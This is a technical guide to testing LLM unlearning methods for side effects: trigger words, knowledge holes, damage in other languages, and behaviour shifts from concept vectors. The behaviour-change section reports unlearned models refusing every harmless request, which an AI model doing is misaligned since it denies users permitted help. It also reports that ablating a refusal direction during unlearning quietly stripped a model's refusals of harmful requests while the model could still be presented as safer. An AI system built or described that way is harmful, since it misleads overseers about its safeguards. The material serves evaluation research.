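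Which planet takes the least time to orbit the Sun?

| | Original | With forget word | With neutral term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Saturn | Saturn | Saturn |
| B | Mercury | Mercury | Mercury |
| C | Mars | SARS-CoV-2 | Gregorian chant |
| D | Neptune | Neptune | Neptune |

The answer is B in every version. A model that knew no astronomy but could rule out the odd option would be right one time in three, so 25% is a lenient standard for guessing on the altered questions.

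The neutral term matters because unlearned models may be fragile in general. Dang and colleagues also attacked their models with misspellings and word substitutions unrelated to forget words. Under TextFooler, a program that replaces important words with synonyms, the base model scored 52.9%, an RMU model 50.5% and an NPO model 43.1%. A model that does worse with any odd wording will also do worse with "SARS-CoV-2", and only the neutral version can show whether the forget word does extra harm.

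If *B* and *U* are the accuracies of the base and unlearned models, the effect to report is

(*U*_forget − *U*_neutral) − (*B*_forget − *B*_neutral).

A negative result means that the forget word lowers the unlearned model's score more than the base model's. The published experiments compare altered questions with the originals, so the calculation has to use original questions in place of neutral ones. For RMU on Zephyr-7B, the result is (47.3 − 56.8) − (59.8 − 58.4) = −10.9 points.

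### Results with "SARS-CoV-2"

Dang and colleagues ran the experiment on nine unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B. Three used representation methods: RMU; Adaptive RMU, which scales the target to the size of the base model's representation; and RSV, which adds a random vector to that representation. The other six paired each of three preference methods with each of two retain losses. The preference methods were NPO, a simplified form called SimNPO, and DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer. The retain losses were KL and MSE, two measures of how far the model's predictions on retain-set text have moved.

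| Zephyr-7B | MMLU (%) | MMLU with "SARS-CoV-2" (%) | Points below base on altered questions | Published reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58.4 | 59.8 | – | – |
| RMU | 56.8 | 47.3 | 12.5 | 19.0 |
| Adaptive RMU | 56.7 | 43.3 | 16.5 | 30.2 |
| RSV | 56.6 | 48.8 | 11.0 | 20.8 |
| NPO + KL | 55.8 | 29.4 | 30.4 | 50.9 |
| NPO + MSE | 56.2 | 43.2 | 16.6 | 27.8 |
| DPO + KL | 53.7 | 40.8 | 19.0 | 31.8 |
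| DPO + MSE | 53.5 | 24.9 | 34.9 | 58.4 |
| SimNPO + KL | 55.9 | 33.3 | 26.5 | 44.4 |
| SimNPO + MSE | 55.9 | 31.2 | 28.6 | 47.9 |

The paper gives an average reduction of 23.3 for the representation methods and 43.3 for the preference methods. These are percentages of the base model's accuracy, not percentage points:

reduction = (base accuracy − unlearned accuracy) / base accuracy × 100.

The averages are about 13.3 and 26.0 percentage points. The published reductions for the preference methods match the accuracies, apart from rounding. Those for the representation methods differ slightly from what the accuracies imply, which is 20.9% for RMU, 27.6% for Adaptive RMU and 18.4% for RSV, an average of 22.3%. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

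On ordinary MMLU questions, all nine models score within five points of the base model. On the altered questions, their scores differ by up to 24 points. NPO and its relatives do worse on average than RMU, so a developer who picks NPO to avoid RMU's problems with forget words may make them worse. The choice of retain loss also matters, but the better choice varies by method. NPO did better with MSE, and DPO did better with KL.

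RMU's advantage over NPO doesn't hold reliably on other models. With the same alteration, RMU scored 34.4% on Llama-3-8B and 27.2% on Mistral-7B, while NPO with KL scored 26.2% and 31.4%. Zephyr-7B is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, and Dang and colleagues applied RMU to both at the same layer with the same *c*, yet the two models' scores differed by 20 points. That is a good reason to test each model separately.

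The papers also disagree about RMU on Zephyr-7B, where Thaker and colleagues found accuracy close to guessing. Differences between training runs may explain this, or the exact trigger may. Dang and colleagues give the trigger as "SARS-CoV-2" in their main text, but their description of the prompt and their sample question have "SARS-CoV-19", which is not the name of any virus. If they ran the test with "SARS-CoV-19", they may have used a weaker trigger. Anyone who publishes such a test should include the exact text of the prompts.

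### Related subjects, longer phrases and larger targets

Real, unaltered questions can contain forget words. Dang and colleagues used two MMLU subjects close to the removed ones, College Biology and Computer Security, to see how unlearned models handle such questions.

| Accuracy (%) | Llama-3-8B, RMU | Llama-3-8B, NPO + KL | Mistral-7B, RMU | Mistral-7B, NPO + KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60.3 | 53.8 | 58.2 | 56.5 |
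| MMLU with forget word | 34.4 | 26.2 | 27.2 | 31.4 |
| College Biology | 34.7 | 30.5 | 25.0 | 32.6 |
| Computer Security | 29.0 | 30.0 | 33.0 | 35.0 |

These models do little better than guessing on either subject. This isn't inevitable, since the RMU model that Li and colleagues made from Zephyr-7B scored 63.2% on College Biology, against 68.1% for the base model. The samples are small, and Computer Security has only 100 questions, so a score of 30% on it has a standard error of about 4.6 points. To tell a trigger effect from lost knowledge, a tester would also have to reword the questions without their technical terms.

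Dang and colleagues took two-word phrases from the WMDP forget sets and measured how close each was in meaning to the document it came from. The closer the phrase, the more it reduced accuracy when they inserted it into MMLU questions. This similarity measure is therefore useful for choosing triggers. The result is also some evidence that a phrase's content matters, not just its oddity, since a phrase like "in addition" would be out of place in an MMLU option too.

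They then took the ten closest phrases at each of four lengths:

| Accuracy on altered MMLU (%) | 2 words | 4 words | 8 words | 16 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 52.7 | 48.3 | 44.6 | 41.8 |
| NPO + MSE | 44.3 | 39.2 | 37.2 | 36.3 |
| DPO + KL | 48.3 | 42.4 | 39.8 | 35.9 |
| NPO + KL | 25.2 | 24.6 | 29.6 | 31.2 |

Longer phrases lowered the first three models' scores more. NPO with KL was already near chance with two-word phrases, so its score could fall little further. The results don't include base-model scores, and sixteen words of out-of-place virology might lower any model's score, so the trend probably overstates the effect of unlearning. For RMU, "SARS-CoV-2" alone lowered the score more than the two-word phrases did, so a test that uses only phrases could miss the worst trigger.

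Theorem 1 does not include the target strength *c*, but Dang and colleagues reasoned that a larger *c* would make forget words disturb the representation more and so increase *η*. When they applied RMU at layer 7 with a range of values for *c*, accuracy on the altered questions tended to fall as *c* rose. This trend is consistent with the theorem, but also with almost any account in which stronger unlearning does more damage. Developers should include altered questions when choosing *c*, because the usual search uses only WMDP and ordinary MMLU. Deeper layers need a larger *c* for effective forgetting, so Dang and colleagues recommend applying RMU at an earlier layer.

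### A conflicting result for NPO

In *BLUR*, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with a list of terms instead of one. They extracted technical terms, such as "Mpro", a coronavirus enzyme, from the WMDP forget set and put a random one into each MMLU question. RMU again did badly, with accuracy falling from 61.0% to 49.7%. But accuracy fell only from 57.5% to 56.8% for NPO, and rose from 57.6% to 59.5% for NPO with KL. It also rose slightly for gradient ascent and for SCRUB, an older method that trains the model away from the base model's predictions on the forget set.

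Hu and colleagues suggest that these methods make forget words unlikely, which makes the inserted option easier to reject. This is only a partial explanation, because MMLU answers are letters and the model never has to produce the term. The choice of words may matter more, since a random item from a long list will often be a weaker trigger than one of the most common terms in the forget set. The two teams also trained their models separately, which may explain some of the difference. Most of the researchers behind *BLUR* had also worked on the original "SARS-CoV-2" experiment, so counting both studies as the work of one group, the finding for RMU has support from two separate groups. The finding for NPO depends on the set-up, so a developer using it should try both frequent and randomly chosen terms before drawing a conclusion.

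### What multiple-choice accuracy cannot show

A multiple-choice test records only which of four letters the model picks, so it doesn't show whether the model would write a sensible paragraph, refuse, produce gibberish or bring up the removed subject. A model can also pick the right letter without being able to write the answer itself.

In *BLUR*, the same models that withstood inserted terms did badly when they had to write a response. Hu and colleagues placed a forget-set question before a harmless one and asked the model to answer both. They measured how much of the base model's answer to the harmless question reappeared, in order, in the unlearned model's response. An overlap of 1 means that all of it reappeared.

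| Zephyr-7B after unlearning | MMLU (%) | MMLU with forget term (%) | Overlap, harmless question alone | Overlap, both questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 57.8 | 58.5 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| NPO | 57.5 | 56.8 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| NPO + KL | 57.6 | 59.5 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| SCRUB | 59.6 | 60.2 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

In one example, a model trained with gradient ascent and a KL retain loss gave a garbled but recognisable explanation of Euler's theorem. When a question about cloning norovirus came first, it produced a few words about a mutation and then a row of hash signs.

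The low overlaps for harmless questions alone show that these models were already damaged before any forget word appeared. Hu and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is close to 1 when a text is predictable to the base model and rises as the text becomes less predictable. The base model's answers to harmless questions had a perplexity of 1.4, while those from NPO with KL, which still scored 57.6% on MMLU, had a perplexity of 447. The drop in overlap from one question to two is harder to interpret because the paper gives no overlap for the base model on paired questions, and a model that answers two questions at once may write less about each.

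Thaker and colleagues ran a similar experiment on TOFU, the set of invented authors, with a better reference, a model retrained without the forgotten authors. They asked about one forgotten author and one retained author in the same prompt. The retrained model got the first wrong and the second right, which is the ideal result. A model trained towards refusal replied "I'm not sure I can help with that" to the whole prompt. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect questions about removed subjects, did not flag the example and answered both questions correctly. More often, both systems refused the whole prompt. Gradient ascent was more stable across the two settings, though weaker overall.

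Some questions can't be split into a harmless part and a forbidden part. Hu and colleagues wrote 50 questions comparing the Harry Potter novels with *The Lord of the Rings* and gave them to models that had unlearned Harry Potter. Another language model graded each response from 1 to 5 for correct information about *The Lord of the Rings*, and more than 80% scored below 3. It is unclear how an ideal model should answer such questions, but a user who asks about the One Ring would expect at least some information about it.

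*BLUR* and the TOFU experiment both include a real question about the removed subject, so they don't isolate the effect of a word. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) comes closer to doing so. The researchers made Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct forget the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster and then asked it harmless questions that used the word "Challenger" in another sense. After unlearning with RMU, the model produced gibberish for all ten questions that spelled the word with a capital C. After unlearning with JensUn, which trains the model to answer "No idea", it put a stray "No" in its answers to six of the ten capitalised questions but only two of the lower-case ones. A capital letter often changes how a model divides a word into tokens, so the difference suggests that the trigger depends on the token as well as the meaning.

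GradDiff, which trains the model away from its original answers, gave repetitive or incoherent responses whether or not the prompt mentioned the capital. NPO rarely produced gibberish, but it twice brought up the disaster without being asked about it, which a multiple-choice test would not detect. JensUn++ and PDU answered fluently every time. The samples are small and cover a single subject, but they show that a method can make a model forget a topic without turning the topic's name into a trigger.

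JensUn looks much better on questions near its forgotten topics when the retain set covers those questions. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) paraphrased 400 retain-set questions nine times each and collected 4,000 responses. Only 4.2% were refusals or repeated fragments of refusals. The rate ranged from 0.5% for questions about space missions to 9.0% for questions close to the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. The model had trained on these questions, so the rate for unfamiliar ones could be higher. The exact phrase "No idea" never appeared, so a search for that phrase alone would have found no refusals.

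A free-form test also needs the base model as a control. Dang and colleagues tried one on a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on BBC news. They asked harmless questions after a few sample questions and answers from either the retain set or the forget set. The base model had unlearned nothing, yet its score fell from 64.2 with retain-set samples to 51.8 with forget-set samples. An RMU model's score fell only from 55.0 to 51.0. Without the base model's result, a tester could have mistaken the RMU model's drop for a trigger effect. The experiment doesn't show that RMU avoids trigger effects, because this model had barely forgotten the news articles, and a stronger setting damaged its answers to both sets of questions.

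To test free-form answers, a developer can write harmless questions for each forget word that use it naturally, such as "How did the COVID-19 pandemic affect air travel?" Each question should have several paraphrases, including some that avoid the forget word and some that change its capitalisation. A person or a grading model then compares the base and unlearned models' answers, marks each as correct, wrong, refused or incoherent, and separately notes any unprompted mention of the removed subject.

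## Testing for harmless knowledge lost along with the target

An unlearned model can fail on questions that contain no forget word. Ko and colleagues used NPO to make a model forget 50 harmful examples about subjects such as drugs and weapons. When they asked it for the best way to catch a butterfly, it began a sentence and then kept repeating "1. P". They use the term "knowledge hole" for a failure on a harmless question that the base model could answer. Inserting trigger words won't find these holes, so a tester needs a way to choose questions that might reveal them.

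### How removal spreads

Because different subjects share a model's parameters, unlearning tends to damage whatever the model represents similarly to the forget set. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) compares answers to retain-set questions before and after unlearning. The closer a question's representation was to the forget set, the more the answer changed. A question can be close to the forget set because it shares words, sentence patterns or concepts with it.

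Scholten and colleagues measured the effect of shared words. A model that has to forget that John Doe is a carpenter should still be able to write "carpenter" in an article about furniture. They ran NPO on TOFU, the set of invented authors, then took 100 passages of Wikipedia text and looked at every token that also occurs in the forget set. For each one they calculated

*p*_unlearned(token | preceding text) − *p*_reference(token | preceding text).

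The average difference was −0.12, and many tokens went from a probability near 1 to 0. Most forget-set tokens are ordinary words that hold sentences together, so this threatens fluency on any subject. The reference model had trained only on the retain set, so this isn't strictly a before-and-after comparison of one model. But the unlearning method that Scholten and colleagues propose showed no such shift against the same reference, which suggests that NPO caused it.

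Unlearning can damage a model's answers to questions that have the same sentence pattern as the forgotten ones, even if the subject is different. Training a model to forget when Benedetto Varchi, a Renaissance historian, was born may also damage its answer to "When was Donald Trump born?". *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) cites earlier work in which performance fell more on questions with the same syntax as the forget set than on questions about related people.

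*RippleBench* (2025) plots a model's accuracy on concepts against their distance from the removed biology. The base model, a version of Llama 3, did well at every distance. All the unlearned models did badly near the target and nearly all did better further away, but the pattern of improvement depended on the unlearning method. A tester can't always guess which subjects count as near. *PrivUn* (2026) reports that when a model was made to forget some people's private details, the forgetting spread to other people's details, but not along explicit relationships such as social networks.

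### How Ko and colleagues generated their questions

A question reveals a knowledge hole if it meets four conditions:

1. It is a valid, well-formed question.
2. The base model answers it well.
3. The unlearned model answers it badly.
4. The forget set doesn't contain the answer.

Ko and colleagues generated questions in two ways. For what they call adjacent knowledge, a language model picked key terms from each forget-set text and wrote a safe, general question about each term. A text about pipe bombs, for example, led to a question about the uses of potassium nitrate in agriculture. They did not use the unlearned model to choose these questions.

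For what they call latent knowledge, they trained a second model, Llama-2-7B, to find questions that make the unlearned model fail. It started from adjacent questions and from questions based on the retain set, and earned a reward for each new question *q* according to the response *r*:

- *J*(*q*, *r*) = 0 if *q* is not a valid question
- *J*(*q*, *r*) = 10 if *q* is valid and *r* is gibberish
- *J*(*q*, *r*) = 0 to 9 otherwise, with more for a worse response

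It also received a bonus for questions that differed from its earlier ones in wording and meaning, so that it couldn't keep repeating one successful question. Ko and colleagues used only the questions that scored 10.

GPT-4o mini then removed invalid questions and any that a forget-set text could help answer. For RMU, this cut the adjacent questions from 1,000 to 105 and the latent ones from 1,627 to 359. Removing similar questions reduced the latent set to 75.

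### Methods, models and results

Ko and colleagues tested four methods. For RMU, they used the Zephyr-7B model that Li and colleagues had released, with hazardous biology as the target. The other three were NPO with ordinary training on the retain set, gradient ascent with a KL retain loss, and LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with training on mismatched answers. They applied these three to Mistral-7B-Instruct, with the 50 harmful examples as the forget set and TruthfulQA as the retain set, and trained until the model no longer gave harmful answers to the forget-set questions.

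GPT-4o mini rated every answer from 1 to 10. A rating of 1 usually meant that the answer was incomplete or gibberish.

| Method | Mean rating, adjacent questions | Adjacent answers rated 1 (%) | Latent answers rated 1 (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 7.3 → 3.5 | 38.5 | 89.4 | 53.5 → 51.2 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 7.3 → 2.3 | 75.2 | 89.4 | 53.5 → 51.6 |
| NPO | 7.3 → 3.7 | 31.7 | 82.3 | 53.5 → 53.6 |
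| RMU | 7.8 → 4.5 | 45.7 | 98.7 | 58.5 → 57.4 |

The base models' answers to the adjacent questions never scored 1. After NPO, nearly a third did, although the MMLU score hadn't fallen. Comparing the rows isn't a fair way to rank the methods, because RMU had a different base model, forget set and retain set from the others.

Damage to adjacent knowledge can come late in training. After 600 steps of LLMU, the model gave harmful answers to only 4% of the forget-set questions and still averaged 7.0 on adjacent questions. By step 740 the harmful answers had stopped, but its average on adjacent questions had dropped to 3.4. A developer who can tolerate a few harmful answers may avoid most of this damage by stopping earlier.

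Results also vary between training runs. Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU three times, updating all the parameters instead of a small added set. The average rating on adjacent questions fell from 7.3 to 5.2, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. Between 21% and 24% of the answers were rated 1, depending on which of three language models rated them. The average conversation score barely changed, from 6.70 to 6.62.

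### What the 98.7% means

The 98.7% figure is 74 out of 75 questions, all chosen because the same model had already answered them with gibberish. Asking them again mostly confirms that the failures are repeatable. The figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter a failure, because a model that fails on one question in a thousand could produce the same percentage if the search tried enough questions.

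It does show that unlearning caused these failures, because the base model averaged 7.7 on the same 75 questions and never received a 1. The evidence is weaker for the other three methods, where the base model averaged only about 6 on the latent questions. The automatic filter enforced the first and fourth conditions but didn't check the second for each question, so some of these questions were probably hard for the base model too. Ko and colleagues also don't describe a search aimed at the base model, which would have shown how many failures such a search finds without unlearning.

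The latent questions for RMU were also fairly close to the target, mostly concerning viruses, vaccines and disease. With the other three methods, the questions extended to cooking, history and mythology. The 98.7% is therefore evidence of gaps in knowledge around virology, and the butterfly question is better evidence that unlearning can damage distant subjects. This is consistent with the finding in *RippleBench* that performance recovers with distance from the target, since a model can do well on average on distant subjects and still have failures that a search can find.

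The adjacent questions give a fairer picture of the damage near the target because nobody selected them for failure. RMU's 45.7% failure rate on them doesn't measure how often the model would fail in ordinary use, since few users ask mainly about terms from virology papers. The figure may also leave out some damage, because RMU's forget set consists of biomedical papers full of harmless information, and the fourth condition excludes any question that they help to answer. Under this rule, failing to define COVID-19 doesn't count as a knowledge hole, though it would probably matter to a hospital using the model.

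### Lost knowledge or a broken answer

Some failures don't look like missing knowledge. When Ko and colleagues asked the model treated with gradient ascent how to wash one's hands, it correctly recommended soap, or a sanitiser with at least 60% alcohol, then began repeating the word "here". The NPO model often broke down where a numbered list would start, including in answers about losing weight. Harmful instructions are also often written as numbered steps, so unlearning may have damaged the model's ability to write such lists.

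LLMU failed differently, with some answers that were readable but irrelevant. When asked how to keep teeth healthy, the model produced a sentence about the risks of eating raw fish. On its latent questions, the answers averaged 2.7 out of 5 for fluency but only 1.1 for relevance. A program that looks for repeated words or nonsense would miss many of these irrelevant answers.

*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly studies damaged answer patterns in models that take both images and text. It defines a knowledge hole as an unintended loss of ability on harmless inputs whose representations lie close to the forget set. In practice, this means a harmless image and question that the base model answers correctly but the unlearned model answers badly or refuses. Unlike Ko and colleagues' work, the study counts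 refusals explicitly.

You et al. wrote 800 probes that reuse the form of a harmful answer with harmless content. Coarse probes keep the overall structure, such as an introduction followed by numbered steps, and have the model use it to plan an event. Fine probes keep short phrases such as "fill A with B". In one fine probe, the user has already considered two ways to open a stubborn jar and asks for others. They drew topics from 150 combinations of everyday subjects and tasks so that the questions wouldn't all be about cooking.

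The forget set contained 6,128 unsafe questions about images, and the retain set came from school science questions. The table shows two of the four standard methods tested. MM-Vet is a general test of image understanding, and GPT-4o rated the answers to the probes.

| Model and method | Harmful answers (%) | MM-Vet | Probes refused (%) | Probe answer quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, base | 65.0 | 23.8 | 1.3 | 7.2 |
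| Trained towards "I don't know" | 5.4 | 23.4 | 32.5 | 4.0 |
| RMU | 0.0 | 25.3 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, base | 17.0 | 47.3 | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| Trained towards "I don't know" | 5.6 | 56.9 | 30.5 | 2.7 |
| RMU | 0.0 | 44.3 | 6.9 | 1.2 |

You et al. say that all four methods made models forget well and keep their general ability, but left severe holes. Their results support this only for the two methods above. After a version of gradient ascent, LLaVA still gave harmful answers 60.3% of the time, so it had hardly forgotten anything, and NPO reduced scores on every general test to zero. The damage also showed up on at least one general test, VizWiz, which uses questions from blind people about their photographs. LLaVA's score on it fell by about a fifth after RMU and a quarter after training towards "I don't know".

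The study also leaves uncertain whether the borrowed patterns caused the failures. The probes require longer and more structured answers than many standard tests, and the study has no matching set of structured tasks without these patterns. A model that had become bad at long answers in general would get the same low ratings. The patterns also come mainly from text, so the probes don't show whether forgetting pictures of weapons makes a model worse at recognising tools, which You and colleagues suggest testing next.

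### Damage in other languages

A developer may remove knowledge of a subject in one language but serve users in many. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU into ten languages and trained Aya-Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, on all of them. They then removed knowledge of two authors in one language at a time and measured what share of the old answers' earlier probability remained.

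Forgetting spread unevenly across languages. After removal in English with GradDiff, the share was 25% in French, 30% in Indonesian and 88% in Hindi. The spread between two languages also depended on which one was used for removal. With an added KL retain loss, removal in English reduced the share in Russian to 38%, while removal in Russian reduced it in English to 20%.

Harmless knowledge followed a similar pattern. After removal in Russian with the same method, correct answers about the other authors kept 56% of their probability in Russian and 87% in English, so a test in English alone would have missed most of the loss. With NPO, these answers kept at least 97% of their probability in every combination of languages, but NPO also removed less of the target knowledge.

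Removing knowledge in one language can do the most damage in another. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues also measured perplexity on ordinary web text, and in four of the ten cases it rose most in a language other than the one used for removal. Removing the authors in Hindi raised perplexity by 0.90 in Hindi and 1.56 in Farsi. The ten languages may have started at different levels, so a larger rise doesn't necessarily mean a worse experience for users. Still, when the researchers removed national stereotypes, Japanese had the largest rise in nine of the ten cases.

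Similarity in syntax between languages predicted the spread of forgetting better than similarity in sounds did, but the correlation was only 0.35 to 0.40. That accounts for at most 16% of the variation, which is too little to justify leaving a language out of the tests.

### Running the test

1. **Choose several distances from the target.** One group of questions should use words from the forget set, another should cover neighbouring subjects without those words, and a third should share only sentence or answer patterns. Add a group with no obvious connection. For neighbouring subjects, *Opt-Out* (2024) picks people whose Wikipedia pages link to each other, and *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) samples 30 facts within three links of the target.
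2. **Write the questions before looking at the unlearned model's answers,** and leave out any that appear in the retain set. Ask for free-form answers of the length that users will want.
3. **Remove questions that ask for the target knowledge.** A person should make this decision, because a filter based on the forget set may also discard harmless questions.
4. **Keep the questions that the base model answers well.** Then ask the base model again and use the new answers for comparison. Some of its good answers will have been lucky, and without a second attempt the unlearned model would get the blame for this.
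5. **Rate both models' answers** without telling the judge which model wrote them.
6. **Repeat the test in every language** that the product supports.

The figures below are invented. "Extra failures" is the unlearned model's failure rate minus the base model's failure rate on its second attempt. The last column is an estimate of how often users ask each kind of question.

| Question group | Questions kept | Base model fails | Unlearned model fails | Extra failures (points) | Share of users' questions (%) |
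|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the forget set | 160 | 8 (5%) | 56 (35%) | 30 | 2 |
| Neighbouring subject | 150 | 6 (4%) | 30 (20%) | 16 | 3 |
| Shared pattern only | 180 | 9 (5%) | 27 (15%) | 10 | 10 |
| No obvious connection | 175 | 7 (4%) | 7 (4%) | 0 | 85 |

Multiplying the last two columns gives the extra failures users would see from each type of question. Questions with forget words fail most often but add only 0.6 failures per 100 user questions. Questions with shared patterns add 1.0, because users ask for lists and instructions much more often than they ask about viruses. The total is about 2.1 extra failures per 100 questions that the base model could answer.

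With 175 questions, the test behind the zero in the bottom row could easily miss a true difference of about four points. This group makes up most of the traffic, so it needs the largest sample.

A tester should then read the failures and sort them into gibberish, irrelevant answers, factual errors, refusals and answers that start well but break down. Asking for a single sentence instead of a list helps to distinguish lost knowledge from a damaged response pattern. If several failures have something in common, the tester can write more questions of that kind to see how far the problem extends.

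An automated search like the one Ko and colleagues used is worth running after this, especially for the group with no obvious connection. The failures it finds belong in a separate list, because adding them to the table would inflate the failure rates.

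## Testing whether honesty, refusal and other general behaviour have changed

Unlearning can also change how a model responds to questions it could still answer. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang and colleagues removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Llama-3-8B in a way designed to make it refuse more. The model then refused every harmless request in their test. But its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where a model can pick the right letter even if it refuses to write anything useful, fell only from 63.8% to 62.5%.

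### Concept vectors

According to the Linear Representation Hypothesis, a model encodes a high-level concept, such as truthfulness or positive sentiment, as a single direction in its representation space. Moving a representation in that direction should then strengthen the concept in the model's output. A concept vector is a vector of length 1 in that direction.

To find one for truthfulness, Dang and colleagues paired TruthfulQA questions with true and false answers. They ran both sets through the base model, recorded the average representation of each text at layer 7, and trained a simple classifier to tell the sets apart. The classifier estimates

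P(true) = σ(**w** · **z** + *b*),

where **z** is the representation, **w** and *b* come from the training, and σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. The concept vector is **v** = **w**/‖**w**‖, the direction in which this estimate rises fastest.

RMU pushes all forget-set text towards one random target. Dang and colleagues' variant, Representational Addition (RAd), keeps the text's own representation and adds a fixed multiple of the concept vector:

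*L*_RAd = *α*_f · E‖**z**_f − (**z**_f,base + *c***v**)‖² + *α*_r · E‖**z**_r − **z**_r,base‖².

Under the controllable side effect hypothesis, this training suppresses the target knowledge, preserves general knowledge and changes the model's behaviour in line with the concept. The change in behaviour is surprising because the loss adds **v** only for text about biology and cybersecurity. The shift probably spreads to questions and instructions because they resemble neither the forget set nor the retain set. A developer could check this by measuring how far the representations of ordinary questions move along **v**.

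### Results with concept vectors and random vectors

The control in these experiments is the same method with a random vector in place of **v**. A change that appears with both vectors probably comes from unlearning in general, while one that appears only with the concept vector comes from the concept.

| Behaviour (%) | Model | Base model | Random vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the true answer (TruthfulQA) | Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 28.6 | 34.1 |
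| Refuses harmless requests | Llama-3-8B | 3.8 | 4.8 | 100.0 |
| Refuses harmless requests | Zephyr-7B | 8.6 | 9.6 | 37.5 |
| Labels negative film reviews positive | Mistral-7B | 3.7 | 5.6 | 32.5 |
| Labels negative film reviews positive | Zephyr-7B | 13.3 | 16.8 | 44.9 |
| Uses Japanese when continuing English text | Zephyr-7B | 0 | 0 | 50 |

All the unlearned models in the table scored close to guessing on WMDP, except the two made from Llama-3-8B, which scored 32% to 34%.

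On the open-ended version of TruthfulQA, the truth vector raised Mistral-7B's scores on four measures of overlap with reference answers by an average of 12.7 points, compared with 0.8 for a random vector. The gap was smaller on Zephyr-7B, at 5.3 points against 2.0, and the random vector did better on one of the four measures. Word overlap is only a rough measure of truth. The difference was clearer on the multiple-choice test, where the truth vector raised scores by an average of 6.6 points on both models and a random vector by less than half a point. But Dang and colleagues built the truth vector from half of the TruthfulQA questions, and they describe holding back the other half only for the open-ended test. If the multiple-choice test included questions used to build the vector, its gains are somewhat inflated.

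The size of the effect is hard to predict. When Dang and colleagues used only 3% of their development data, the classifier was right 56.3% of the time, little better than chance, yet the unlearned model's score on BLEU, one of the four overlap measures, rose by 8.9 points. With 60% of the data, the classifier was right 72.0% of the time and BLEU fell by 5.3 points. The two models had almost the same WMDP and MMLU scores, so a developer could not have told them apart with the usual tests.

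The effect also depends on the method and the layer. With the truth vector as its target, ordinary RMU improved Zephyr-7B's multiple-choice truthfulness by only about one point, although it had a larger effect on Mistral-7B. RAd's effect weakened when Dang and colleagues applied it at layer 15 and nearly vanished at layer 30.

The same study also tested ablation, the opposite operation, which suppresses a concept. When the refusal direction was ablated during unlearning, Llama-3-8B's refusals of harmful requests fell from 98.1% to 1.9%. With a random direction, the rate stayed at 98.1%. Someone could therefore present a model as safer because it has unlearned hazardous biology when it has also stopped refusing harmful requests on other subjects. Llama-3-8B's MMLU score did fall, from 63.8% to 55.1%, but that drop does not show that refusals have changed.

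Dang and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained one of eleven phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I do not". This method counts "I do not recommend the blue one" as a refusal and gibberish as compliance. The jump to 100% and the drop to 1.9% are too large for such errors to explain, but the errors would matter for a change of a few percentage points.

Some developers may want a refusal vector, so that the model openly declines questions about what it has forgotten. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) proposes one such method, ReVa, to make unlearned models more honest. Developers have to apply ReVa after RMU or a similar method, because training the model to refuse without that step produced only superficial refusals. Given the Llama-3-8B experiment, anyone using a refusal vector should also test how often the model now refuses harmless requests.

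### Why a random vector rarely matches a concept

Dang and colleagues prove that a random target is unlikely to point towards honesty or refusal by accident. The proof uses a result from geometry, Lévy's lemma. On a sphere with many dimensions, any function that changes slowly from point to point is close to its average almost everywhere. The overlap between a random unit vector **u** and a fixed concept vector **v**, written ⟨**u**, **v**⟩, is such a function. Its average is zero, because every **u** has an opposite, −**u**, that cancels it. In *d* dimensions, this gives

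P(|⟨**u**, **v**⟩| ≤ *ε*) ≥ 1 − 2 exp(−(*d* − 1)*ε*²/2).

With *d* = 4,096, as in Zephyr-7B, and *ε* = 0.05, the exponent is about −5.12 and the probability is at least 0.988. If *c* = 16, a random vector with an overlap of 0.05 would move forget-set text by only 0.8 along the concept direction, compared with 16 for the concept vector.

This guarantee covers one concept at a time. A model may encode hundreds of concepts that a developer cares about, and the vector is more likely to overlap noticeably with at least one of them than with any particular one.

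The proof also assumes that every direction is equally likely, but Dang and colleagues describe RMU's vector as having each entry drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 before scaling. All the entries are then positive, and two such vectors have an overlap of about 0.75, not zero, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Dang and colleagues measured the overlap of random vectors with their truth, sentiment and refusal vectors and found values close to zero, which is reassuring for those three. A developer can make the same check in minutes.

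### When a random vector changes behaviour anyway

Near-zero overlap does not guarantee unchanged behaviour, as one of Dang and colleagues' own controls illustrates. They asked Mistral-7B to label positive film reviews with one word, "positive" or "negative":

| Mistral-7B on positive reviews (%) | Right label | Wrong label | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 89.8 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Random vector | 6.1 | 0.7 | 93.2 |
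| Vector towards negative sentiment | 36.0 | 62.8 | 1.2 |

The model with the random vector had almost stopped giving usable answers. The few labels it gave were right about 90% of the time, as the base model's had been. It may therefore still have been able to tell whether a review was positive, but lost the ability to reply in the required form. A tester who counted only wrong labels would have seen errors fall from 10.2% to 0.7%.

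This model scored 25.3% on WMDP, which looks like successful unlearning, but its MMLU score was 51.3%, about eight points below the base model's. In the experiment with negative reviews, another version of Mistral-7B, also unlearned with a random vector, failed to give a valid label only 0.5% of the time and scored 55.9% on MMLU. Developers therefore have to test the exact model they plan to release.

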